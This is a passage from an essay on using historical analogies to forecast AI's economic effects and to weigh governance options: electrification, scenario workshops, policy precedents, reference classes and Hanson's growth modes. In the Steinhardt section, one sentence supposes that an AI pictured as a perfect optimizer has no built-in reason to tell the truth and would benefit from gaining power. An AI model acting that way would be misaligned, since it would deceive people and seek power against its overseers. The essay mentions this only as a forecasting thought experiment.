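5. Materials moved through the factory faster, and a fault in one department no longer stopped all the others. The same workers and capital produced more.

Devine (1983) likewise found in *From Shafts to Wires* that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same labor and capital.

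By 1920 the hourly wages of American industrial workers, adjusted for prices, were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, largely because war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. David and Wright think that expensive labor gave firms another reason to reorganize, and that the surge came from the two changes together. They also found that countries that started later moved faster, so the long American delay was partly a result of going first. British factories had caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s, and Japan's switch was more complete than America's by 1930.

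### Which links hold for AI

The next step is to put AI beside each link in the chain and judge whether the link holds in late 2026.

| Factory electrification | Counterpart for AI | Does the link hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Old steam plant still worked, so owners kept it | Existing software, procedures and job descriptions | Partly. AI runs on computers that firms already own, but the old procedures still work too |
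| Motors first turned the old shafts | Employees use AI in jobs that are otherwise unchanged | Probably, in many firms |
| Electricity was expensive until large power stations spread | Access to AI | No. AI reached users over existing data networks, often with a free version |
| The big gains required redesigned factories | Work redesigned around AI | Unclear. Some redesign seems necessary, but AI can do part of it |
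| Expensive labor pushed owners to reorganize | Pressure from rising wages | Mostly no. American hourly pay rose about 1% in real terms over the past year |

The broken links have opposing effects. Easy access should make AI spread faster than electricity did, while weaker wage growth gives employers less reason to reorganize. The fourth link could matter most because an AI agent can write the software or draft the procedures that a new way of working needs, whereas an electric motor couldn't plan a factory. But managers still have to decide who does what, and employees have to accept it.

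Economists had a similar dispute about computers. Jack Triplett argued that computer prices were falling far faster than electricity prices ever had, so the old timescale was irrelevant. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, replied that the pace depended much less on the technology's price than on how hard it was to change everything around the technology. If that is right, cheap AI removes the delay in the third link but leaves most of the delay in the fourth.

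It is also unclear when to start counting. David compared the dynamo with the computer, and the same paper suggested that networked hand-held and wearable devices might be the equivalent of the unit drive. Smartphones, which are similar but less specialized than the tools David had in mind, spread during the 2010s. But according to *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026), American output per hour grew by only about 1.5% a year in that decade, roughly half the rate of 1995–2004. Someone could now say that AI is the real unit drive of the computer age, in which case the decades of waiting are over and a surge is due. The same history supports opposite forecasts, depending on whether AI corresponds to the first motors or to the later redesign.

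David concluded from the history only that it was too early in 1990 to give up on computers. He never claimed that it gave a timetable. The paper from 2000 calculates that the share of factory power supplied by motors driving individual tools and machines grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and that the equivalent share for computers grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997, but it says such matches are probably coincidences.

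The latest US productivity figures don't settle the question for AI. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is above the 1.8% a year that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson needs to win a bet about the 2020s (*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*). Ma (2026) reports the optimistic reading in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. But 2.2% is also the average since 1947 (newmoney, 2026), and CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjustments for working hours and how intensively firms use their equipment.

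Fortune (2026) describes research at the US Federal Reserve that fits the story of the old shafts better. Output per hour has risen well in recent years, but total factor productivity has barely grown since a surge after the pandemic. The researchers interpret this as individual employees working faster while the workforce as a whole hasn't necessarily become more efficient. The gap between the two measures could also mean that workers have more equipment, and it doesn't show how much of the change is due to AI.

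A narrower conclusion carries over: firms that add AI without redesigning the work will probably gain less than firms that redesign it, so weak early figures are poor evidence that AI has little to offer. The number of years doesn't carry over. Alexander's question has a fairly clear answer here. Even the narrower conclusion would be wrong if firms that changed nothing else gained as much from AI as firms that reorganized.

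### Mappings go out of date

The last column of the table would have looked different two years ago, and some of it will soon be wrong. Anyone who keeps such a table should date each judgment and recheck it before relying on it. In mid-2024, for example, a careful comparison of AI with electricity could have listed three differences: governments regulated electricity heavily as a public utility but didn't regulate AI that way, AI needed no new transmission network, and AI companies were starting to build systems that act on their own.

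The first difference needs more careful wording because AI is now regulated, at least in Europe. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models. Unlike the AI Act, though, electricity regulation often controls prices and requires companies to serve every household, because a local grid is a natural monopoly. Lessons from electricity about inspections and penalties are therefore easier to apply to AI than they were, but lessons about price controls are as doubtful as before.

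The second difference still holds for the delivery of AI services, but not for their power supply. Large data centers need so much electricity that utilities are planning new power lines and power stations for them. Anyone who removed "shortage of transmission capacity" from the list of questions in 2024 now has reason to restore it.

The third difference has grown, because agents that carry out long tasks were mostly a plan in 2024 and are now in everyday use. This weakens any conclusion that depends on AI waiting, like a motor, for someone to switch it on. It is also why the table's fourth link is now "unclear", when "holds" would have been fair two years ago.

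A difference between AI and brains can still hold after the fact used to support it goes out of date. People often say that engineers can read every connection in an artificial network, while biologists have completely mapped only the nervous system of a tiny roundworm. The roundworm claim is now outdated, because researchers published a full wiring diagram of a fruit fly larva's brain in 2023 and of an adult fly's in 2024. Nobody has one for a human brain, so the contrast still holds for the most important case.

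## Using several comparisons to frame questions, scenarios and policies

Often several comparisons hold up when tested, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. As machines spread, bank tellers grew in number, wages in early industrial Britain stalled for decades, and working horses lost nearly all their work. Any of these patterns might hold for AI. Someone still deciding what to investigate can use all three cases, while making a single prediction requires choosing among them.

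A tested comparison can supply a question, a possible cause, a warning sign and a policy to consider. The British case raises the question of whether AI will make expert work easier to learn and so weaken the bargaining position of the people who do it now. The warning sign would be output per worker rising while experienced staff get no raise, and one policy to consider is temporary wage support. The bank teller case suggests a different cause, growth in demand as a service gets cheaper to provide. If AI has the same effect, we would expect firms to hire more people in jobs where it does part of the work.

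Where the cases suggest different outcomes, the differences show what people need to find out. The labor a service needs equals the amount sold times the labor per unit. If AI halves the labor per unit, employment falls unless customers buy at least twice as much. Data on how much more people buy when AI makes a service cheaper would therefore help more than another argument about whether AI resembles a cash machine. The horse case shows that people also need to measure how much labor each unit still requires. People bought far more transport after engines arrived, but that didn't help the horses because the horse labor in each trip had fallen almost to zero.

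### Scenarios and policies

Scenario planners turn uncertainties like these into stories about the future. Nautilus' *Why Narrating the Future May Be Better Than Trying to Predict It* describes how they choose a focus, list the forces that could affect it and rank them by strength. They then set each of the strongest forces to high or low and write a story for each combination. In a plan for a region's water, one story might begin with less mountain snow and end with factories running short of water. They look for futures that differ as much as possible, whether or not they are likely or attractive.

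Past cases are a good source of forces to put on the list. The case of bank tellers suggests growth in demand, and the case of horses suggests the share of tasks left for people. If each force has two possible outcomes, these two give four scenarios. With n forces there are 2ⁿ combinations, so five would give 32, which is why planners rank the forces first.

The next step is to look for a policy that does tolerably well in all the stories. One common way is to calculate each policy's *regret* in each future, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for that future. The scores below are invented, and 10 is the best result.

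| Policy | AI works out as for bank tellers | As in early industrial Britain | As for horses | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and see | 10 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Retrain workers | 9 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Give every citizen a stake in AI companies | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Wage support that grows if wages fall | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Wage support has a smaller largest regret than any other policy, although it isn't the best policy in any column. The calculation doesn't require probabilities, which is useful when nobody can agree on them, but the result depends heavily on which futures are in the table. Without the horse comparison, retraining is the best choice, with a largest regret of 1 against 2 for wage support. Including one extreme comparison can change which policy is chosen, so that comparison needs at least as much testing as the others.

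### A workshop with history at lunch

In *backcasting*, people start from a future they want and work out how the world could have got there. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025), in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, give several reasons for working backward. Possible futures multiply the further ahead one looks, and fixing the end point leaves fewer paths to consider. People also find it hard to imagine a world very different from the present. And asking what will probably happen can distract them from asking what they want to happen.

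The researchers worried that AI might change society more than participants could imagine, so they added historical cases. On June 12, 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute, which presented the cases, brought 12 people together in Washington for seven hours. The participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had a connection to one of the organizers.

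Each of two groups received a hopeful scenario for 2045. In "Rising Choir", humanoid robots do more than 95% of daily tasks, the world economy is twenty times larger, and an AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. collects the opinions of billions of people so that they can govern themselves directly. In "The Singularis", people with AI enhancements live peacefully alongside people without them, and everyone works ten hours a week. Each group had an hour to imagine that it had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how its scenario came about. A professional journalist then interviewed the groups' spokespeople as if the books were real.

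Over lunch, the institute's staff presented three cases from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. One was about machines that displaced workers, one about electricity and investment bubbles, and one about monopolies. Each came with questions about AI, such as how to prevent a bubble or whether a few companies would control essential services. The groups then revised their stories.

Much of the morning's discussion had been about what was wrong with the scenarios. The Rising Choir group doubted that V.O.I.C.E. would give enough weight to experts, or that AI would make the economy twenty times larger. The doubt about the economy was reasonable, since it would have to grow by about 15% a year from 2024. The Singularis group did sketch a path in which patients demand AI implants for chronic illnesses and the treatments gradually become enhancements. But its members questioned the ten-hour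 working week, since many people get satisfaction and status from their jobs.

In the afternoon, both groups turned to institutions. The Rising Choir group discussed which twentieth-century institutions would need rebuilding, and brought up Elinor Ostrom's research on people who manage complicated shared problems without a central government. The Singularis group discussed who could regulate AI at all. Its members thought governments lacked the expertise and universities couldn't afford even to reproduce the results of commercial labs. They also suspected that large companies were proposing licenses for AI developers to influence the rules in their favor.

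Lempert and colleagues think the history helped to cause this change, but the workshop can't show that it did. No group worked without the history, and both groups had already spent an hour on the task. They had voiced their objections and heard the other group's ideas, so the second session might have gone much the same without the history. Participants had also received 30 pages of historical material before the morning session, so that session doesn't show how they would have worked without any history. The Rising Choir group had already brought up the power of large technology companies before anyone presented the case on monopolies.

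The researchers acknowledge that they did no formal evaluation. They suggest surveying participants before and after, analyzing what people say, and running some workshops without the history. Those control groups would need the same amount of time and preferably a lunchtime talk on another subject. It would also help to vary the cases, since all three were about economic upheaval and the closing discussion was largely about monopolies, investment and displaced workers. A case about weapons treaties might have led participants to raise different topics.

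### If AI turns out to be like this

Comparing AI with several technologies can also show which features of AI matter when choosing a policy. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, partly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in the same ways as these technologies. Vermeer works out what AI would have to be like for each precedent to be useful, rather than picking the closest match. This depends in particular on how dangerous AI is, how expensive it is to develop and whether it depends on physical things that governments can control.

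The internet is the encouraging case. The American government paid for much of the early research, then deliberately handed control to private organizations, which developed the technology through open discussion of proposed standards. This worked well partly because nobody at the start saw a serious threat to human safety. But the government also lost some control, and one of the standards bodies later refused its request to make lawful surveillance easier.

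US export controls on encryption went badly. For about two decades the United States treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users abroad got it anyway because algorithms are easy to copy. There is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Engineers also built weaker "export-grade" options into security standards, and researchers were still finding vulnerabilities connected with those options in 2023.

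Attempts to restrict genetic engineering have both succeeded and failed. In the 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and worried that modified microbes might cause cancer. They voluntarily stopped some experiments, and in 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. But in 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited, despite existing rules and public warnings. Vermeer argues that the outcomes differed partly because a small group of researchers could agree on laboratory safety, while editing embryos raised ethical disputes among many more people.

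Nuclear technology is the precedent for strict international control, because it is dangerous and expensive and needs materials that inspectors can track. Vermeer's conditions fit into a small decision table:

| If AI proves to be... | Start from | Consider | Think again if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that governments can track | Nuclear technology | An international agency that monitors development and shares the benefits | Ordinary computers are enough to build dangerous models |
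| Low in risk | The internet | Public money for research, with private groups setting standards | Serious threats to safety or national security appear |
| Dangerous but cheap to develop | Genetic engineering | Rules that researchers negotiate through trusted scientific bodies | Researchers can't agree on what the risks are |
| Dangerous and hard to control except by restricting software | Encryption, as a warning | Cooperation with companies before any export controls | Governments find equipment that they can control instead |

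Different kinds of AI can belong in different rows. Vermeer limits the report to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, but warns against treating even that as a single technology. A program that suggests captions for photos doesn't need the same rules as one that can help design a virus.

The table also omits the possibility that AI is dangerous and very expensive to develop, but cheap to copy. A country that has built one nuclear bomb needs more uranium or plutonium for the next, while a second copy of an AI model needs only storage space. In that case, controls on equipment could work well until somebody stole or published the model. Vermeer notes that the end products of AI development are digital, but none of the report's three scenarios covers this combination.

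An early test of the third row came in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, much as the biologists had paused their experiments. Developers ignored it, including many who had signed. Vermeer argues that this was because AI researchers, unlike the biologists, didn't agree on the risks. The report concludes that AI is "like all these examples, and none of them", which is reasonable for a technology whose properties are still changing. But Vermeer chose precedents that people were already discussing, so the table should be a starting point for adding less famous ones.

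### Giving each comparison a weight

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt wanted comparisons for a different purpose, to predict how future AI systems would behave. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) notes that AI systems often gain new abilities as they get bigger, so extending current trends misses important changes. He therefore suggests using several "anchors", or classes of things that broadly resemble future AI.

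Each comparison leads to different predictions. Current systems are a good starting point but provide little evidence about abilities that don't exist yet. Comparing AI with humans draws attention to things people did better than AI in 2022, such as using tools, learning a subject from one textbook and pursuing a goal for months. A thought experiment in which AI is a perfect optimizer leads to less comfortable predictions. A system rewarded in training for producing probable text has no built-in reason to tell the truth, and power would help an optimizer achieve almost any goal.

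Predictions based on the human anchor have been fairly accurate since then. AI agents now routinely use software tools and carry out long tasks, though Steinhardt's example was a goal that takes months. Thought experiments have a mixed record on details. Steinhardt points out that early ones described a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, when many systems of varying ability seemed more likely.

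In a follow-up post, *Anchor Weights for ML* (ML stands for machine learning), Steinhardt gave each anchor a number:

| Anchor | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI systems | 4 | 37% |
| Complex systems, such as ecosystems and economies | 3 | 28% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 19% |
| Evolution | 0.5 | 5% |
| The economy | 0.4 | 4% |
| Humans | 0.3 | 3% |
| Corporations | 0.2 | 2% |
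| Biological systems | 0.2 | 2% |
| Non-human animals | 0.1 | 1% |

The idea comes from forecasting, where successful forecasters tend to average over several views of the world. Steinhardt gives broad classes more weight than single examples, so humans get only 3% of the weight. A reader objected that humans are the only known things that think as a general AI would, and that people who took the brain seriously had correctly predicted the success of neural networks. Steinhardt answered that humans are a single data point and that people already rely too much on the comparison with humans without noticing.

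Steinhardt's exact numbers matter less than the range he considers defensible. He would accept someone giving thought experiments twice or half the weight of current systems, but not five times or a fifth. He thinks many people hold one of those extreme positions without saying so.

Another commenter found the exercise hard because future AI will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that it is better to discuss specific disagreements, but defended the weights as a quick way to reveal hidden ones. For prediction, the commenter has the stronger point, because the comparison with humans might deserve a high weight when asking which skills AI will learn and almost none when asking how fast it can copy itself.

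Averaging also works better for predictions than for policies. If one anchor gives an estimate of two years and another gives ten, a forecaster can combine them. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, describes one way to do this, which is to mix two probability distributions. But a government can't usefully average the rules for plutonium and websites, so it has to choose a policy that works in both cases or wait to learn which case applies.

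### The case against "futurethink"

Stories about the future tend to feel more probable than they are. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) use "futurethink" to mean predicting the effects of AI and other new technologies from fictional scenarios. They warn that reading such scenarios may make people worse at judging risk.

One reason is the *conjunction fallacy*. Adding an event to a story can never make it more probable, since P(A and B) is at most P(A). If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is only about 33%. Yet a detailed story often seems more believable, because each event appears to explain the next. In the 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this even among professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the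 Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations with the Soviet Union. They gave higher estimates than a group asked only about the break in relations.

Fear makes the problem worse, because people frightened by a possibility tend to stop asking how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson cite research finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the military to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which raised the risk of an accidental war. Fiction can have similar effects. President Bill Clinton increased spending on defense against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller with a biologically implausible plot.

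More recently, the researcher Saffron Huang raised a related objection to AI 2027, a detailed scenario from 2025 about the near future of AI. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Huang argues that its creators presented their research as a very specific story, creating an illusion for readers who haven't thought much about AI. Huang also thinks that trying to predict AI accurately makes good outcomes less likely. Advocates of backcasting similarly worry that forecasts make the future look like something that merely happens to us.

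Exploratory planners reply that they aren't predicting anything. Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024) accepts that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI, but suggests that using several can widen the range of futures people consider and give them a shared language for discussing which to aim for. *Considering the role of individual cognition when using scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023) reports similar advice from a speaker named Parker, that decision-makers may find an unwelcome future less threatening when planners present it as a possibility, and so be more willing to consider what they would do. Parker conceded that vivid detail draws attention to rare disasters that people neglect, but can also make them seem likelier than they are.

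Montgomery and Nelson accept much of this reply. Their example of a useful scenario is Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise in which American policymakers responded to a fictional smallpox attack. It exposed a lack of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities. Those findings didn't depend on how likely a smallpox attack was, since a hospital with no spare beds will struggle in any large epidemic. Planners can test other scenarios by asking whether the lesson would still matter if the story never came true.

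Calling a story "only a possibility" does less to keep readers from expecting it to happen. In *What if Pigs Really Could Fly?*, Rasmussen (2021) says that the more people think about one outcome, the more they expect it, and recommends thinking through unlikely alternatives too. But Montgomery and Nelson warn that even people who receive several scenarios often fix on one of them. The label also doesn't fit work like AI 2027, which Huang describes as aiming for accurate prediction. A scenario that makes predictions should be judged on how probable they are.

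Montgomery and Nelson also advise keeping scenarios close to existing trends. They recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future", without machine learning methods that don't yet exist or heroic assumptions about technology. This rule would exclude a lot of nonsense, but it might also have excluded a scenario written in 2020 that accurately described the AI agents of 2026. A set of scenarios should therefore include at least one that breaks the rule, with a note on which assumption breaks it.

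### When the data arrive

Comparisons matter less as people learn more about the subject itself. At the start of an epidemic, as with the swine flu of 1976, officials may have little evidence to use except earlier epidemics. Within weeks, epidemiologists may be able to estimate R, the average number of people each patient infects, from case counts. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Officials then no longer need to compare the virus with the 1918 flu to judge whether it is spreading, though they might still need the comparison to think about how deadly it could become.

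For AI, models can replace comparisons in the same piecemeal way. Figures on prices and sales could replace the bank teller comparison as a guide to demand, while early industrial Britain remained the best available guide to how long wages might take to recover. Each comparison's predictions are worth writing down before the figures come in, because otherwise its supporters can adjust it afterward to fit whatever happened.

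Models have weaknesses of their own. Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures*, argue that models represent what people already know, while surprises come from what they don't. Many statistical models also assume that patterns in the data stay stable over time. If those patterns change, models fitted to different fifty-year periods will make different projections.

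People also change their behavior because of what a model predicts. During the coronavirus pandemic, governments used scenarios of rapid spread to justify strict quarantines, which slowed the virus and kept the scenarios from coming true. Anyone who compared the projections with the actual number of cases might have wrongly concluded that the models were bad. Derbyshire and colleagues recommend combining models with other ways of exploring the future.

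A statistical model of American factory productivity fitted to the three decades before 1919 would have looked reliable throughout that period and then missed the surge of the 1920s. An economist whose model of AI fits today's data well can use that history to ask which slow change, still too small to show up in the figures, might make the model fail.

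## Turning past cases into forecasts

Past cases can also provide a numerical forecast. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked the members to write down how long the book would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked one of them, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average.

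Fox knew all this when he made his own guess, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the education ministry had lost interest, and nobody used the book. Kahneman warns in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the close match between Fox's figures and the result was a fluke. The other teams' experience could give only a rough estimate, but that was enough to show that two years was far too short.

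### The outside view

People take the *outside view* when they forecast from the results of similar past cases before looking at the details of the present one. Kahneman's team had taken the inside view, working forward from the chapters they had already written. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) explains why the inside view tends to make plans too optimistic. A building is ready on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike and the weather holds. Each problem may be unlikely, but there are many of them. If ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 40% chance of at least one.

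The similar past cases form a *reference class*, a set that people treat as similar enough to the present case to supply a base rate. The details of the present case still count, but only as far as they help to predict the outcome. Kahneman and Tversky's example is an editor who expects a new novel to sell 12,000 copies, when novels of that kind sell 4,000 on average. Given two manuscripts, the editor can tell which will sell better about 80% of the time. Tossing a coin would work 50% of the time, so they rescale the editor's skill to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction. The forecast is then:

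average + skill × (estimate − average) = 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

An editor with no skill should predict 4,000 for every book.

Forecasts based on a reference class of similar past cases almost never predict a runaway success. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, arguing that anyone who tries to pick out the exceptions will also pick many ordinary cases by mistake. Avoiding such picks is good advice for a publisher with hundreds of books, but it is less helpful for AI. People disagree about whether AI is an exception, and a reference class of ordinary technologies will give an ordinary forecast whether or not it is.

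Kahneman and Tversky had not tested their procedure systematically. They also thought that some questions, such as when doctors would find a cure for leukemia, had few or no useful precedents. In less extreme cases, they suggested changing the unit of comparison. The costs of developing two unrelated products may have little in common, but planners can still compare the percentage by which each went over budget.

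### Structured analogies

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, suspected that people who forecast from analogies stop searching once they find one that supports what they already expect. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2007, propose a procedure to prevent this:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and, if possible, lists the possible outcomes.
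2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert notes how each case resembles the present one and how it differs, scores the similarity from 0 to 10, and records which of the listed outcomes is closest to what happened.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong took the outcome of the case with the highest score.

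For example, one expert considered a telephone company's hostile bid for another company and rated three past cases out of 10 for similarity: a bank takeover (8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The possible outcome closest to that of the bank takeover was a purchase at about the original offer price, so that became the forecast.

Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a standoff between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that experts might have recognized, and offered three to six possible outcomes for each of the eight.

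| Basis of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts who listed one case | 38% |
| Experts who listed two or more cases | 56% |
| Experts who listed two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The rule also did better than the experts' own judgment about their cases. After filling in the questionnaire, the experts made their own predictions, and 42% were correct. In the 22 instances where an expert's prediction differed from what the listed cases implied, the expert was right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Long experience in conflict management didn't improve accuracy.

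The gain is encouraging, but eight conflicts are a small sample, and the results varied a lot between them. Unaided experts did better on the nurses' dispute, and experts using structured analogies got the telephone takeover right only 8% of the time, far below chance. The 60% figure comes from 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong also didn't assign experts to methods at random. People who can think of several cases may be better forecasters anyway, so the table can't show that asking someone for a second case would make their forecast more accurate.

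Later tests found smaller gains for experts working alone. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to predict the results of two government programs, one that subsidized students' laptops and one that taught parents about internet safety. The researchers used a looser version of the method, in which experts listed and scored cases but made the final forecast themselves. The average error with this method was 8.4% smaller than for unaided experts, though it was larger on two of the five questions. The experts using it thought of only about one case each.

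Ten other experts used the Delphi method, in which people make forecasts anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They listed no past cases, but their error was 27% smaller than the unaided experts'. Five more experts met in a restaurant, pooled their cases and agreed on forecasts, which cut the error by 54.4%. But they were a single group, all five were highly expert, and Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration.

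In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised description of a European space mission and asked them to choose which of five ranges described how far it would achieve its aims. Unaided, 22.6% chose correctly, compared with 27.3% when they used analogies. Both percentages would fit 12 correct answers, from 53 students the first time and 44 the second, so the rise may only mean that some students who were wrong didn't come back. Groups that pooled their cases were right 57.1% of the time, but most of the students had already worked on the question in earlier sessions.

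*Superforecasting reality check* (Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) reports that extra training in structured analogies improved people's forecasts. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos worked on all three of these later studies, so other teams still need to test the method.

### Five cases and one swap

Green and Armstrong's rule uses only the closest case. A natural alternative is to use all the cases and give the similar ones more weight:

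forecast = sum(s × y) / sum(s)

Here s is a case's similarity score, and y is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a court wants to know whether a new AI translation tool will reduce the number of interpreters by at least a fifth within ten years. All the cases, scores and outcomes below are invented.

| Past case | Similarity (s) | Did jobs fall by a fifth? (y) | s × y |
|---|---|---|---|
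| A printing machine | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| An accounting program | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| An automatic telephone exchange | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| A booking website | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| A drafting program | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **30** | | **19** |

The forecast is 19/30, or about 63%. Another forecaster might think a payment machine is a better comparison than the printing machine and give it the same score of 8. Jobs didn't fall after the payment machine arrived, so replacing the printing machine with it lowers the forecast to 11/30, or about 37%. Under Green and Armstrong's rule, the same swap would change the forecast from yes to no.

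The scores matter less than the choice of cases. If the forecaster keeps the printing machine but lowers its score from 8 to 5, the forecast falls only to 59%. With a hundred equally weighted cases, swapping one would change the forecast by at most one percentage point.

In Green and Armstrong's study, using only the closest case got 46% of forecasts right, compared with 39–40% for four rules that drew on every case, including some that weighted cases by similarity. Each forecast picked one outcome from a list, so these results don't show how accurate a probability such as 63% would be.

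### Which class does AI belong to?

The *reference class problem* is that every case belongs to many classes, and each class can have a different base rate. Kahneman and Tversky's editor could compare the new novel with the same author's other books, with books on the same topic or with all hardcover novels. The widest class has the most data but includes many books that are nothing like this one. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there may be only two of them. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* notes that a question usually has several outside views.

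Choosing a class of past cases is much harder for AI. It could belong with software products, with electricity and the steam engine, or with the arrival of a new intelligent species. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with past changes in the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, uses estimates of world output over two million years. Growth looks fairly steady for long periods and then switches to a much faster rate. Hanson calls these periods growth modes, and adds the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison. His preferred model gives these doubling times:

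| What was growing | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | About 145 times |

In Hanson's model, the world economy's doubling time approaches 6.3 years as the industrial part of the economy outgrows the older part. The doubling time was about 15 years when Hanson wrote, and the economy has not yet doubled in 6.3 years.

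If growth switches once more, and the speed-up matches one of those in the table, the next doubling time will be 6.3 years divided by about 150, 250 or 145, which gives 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson suggests in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article for general readers, that human-level machine intelligence could cause the switch. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace human workers would affect almost everything.

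These results are less precise than they look. Hanson fitted a second model, which adds four exponential curves together. It matches the historical data nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but its possible doubling times for the next mode range from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's 2008 article starts from the observed doubling time of 15 years and uses speed-ups of 60 and 250. Dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months, yet Hanson puts the range at a week to a month. In Hanson (2000), a later version of the original paper, the new doubling time is in days, and Hanson says the pattern only "weakly suggests" it.

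The dates vary even more. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as the hunting or farming mode did, the preferred model puts the next switch in 1976 or 1996. Comparing it with the growth of brains gives 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-curve model forecast that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred model forecast 22-fold.

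Yudkowsky replied that human-level AI doesn't belong in Hanson's class of past revolutions. Farmers and factory workers had much the same brains as hunters, so the earlier revolutions didn't change the minds that made the inventions, but AI would. He expected AI to bring an even more abrupt change than Hanson did.

Hanson has a partial answer. His forecast requires machines to do most mental work as well as people do and to be quick and cheap to make, but they don't have to become smarter than people. He concedes, however, that nobody understands well how or why the Industrial Revolution began. Without an explanation of the earlier speed-ups, the comparison doesn't meet Bartha's requirement for a stated link, and nobody can check whether the same cause would operate again.

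### What people mean by "outside view"

Part of this dispute is about what counts as an "outside view". Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complains that people now use the term for many methods that involve no reference class, such as extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. One model of when advanced AI will arrive appears on the post's lists of both outside and inside views. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class, and thinks the other methods gain credibility from the good reputation of reference-class forecasting.

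Kokotajlo argues in the post that the outside view would work much better for advanced AI if there had been many earlier takeoffs to learn from. He is responding to someone who claimed the opposite, that any attempt to understand advanced AI must use the outside view because nobody has seen it take off. He later added a point from Yudkowsky, that a reference class needs more cases and closer similarities than an ordinary analogy. By that standard, Hanson's growth modes are a quantitative analogy rather than a reference class.

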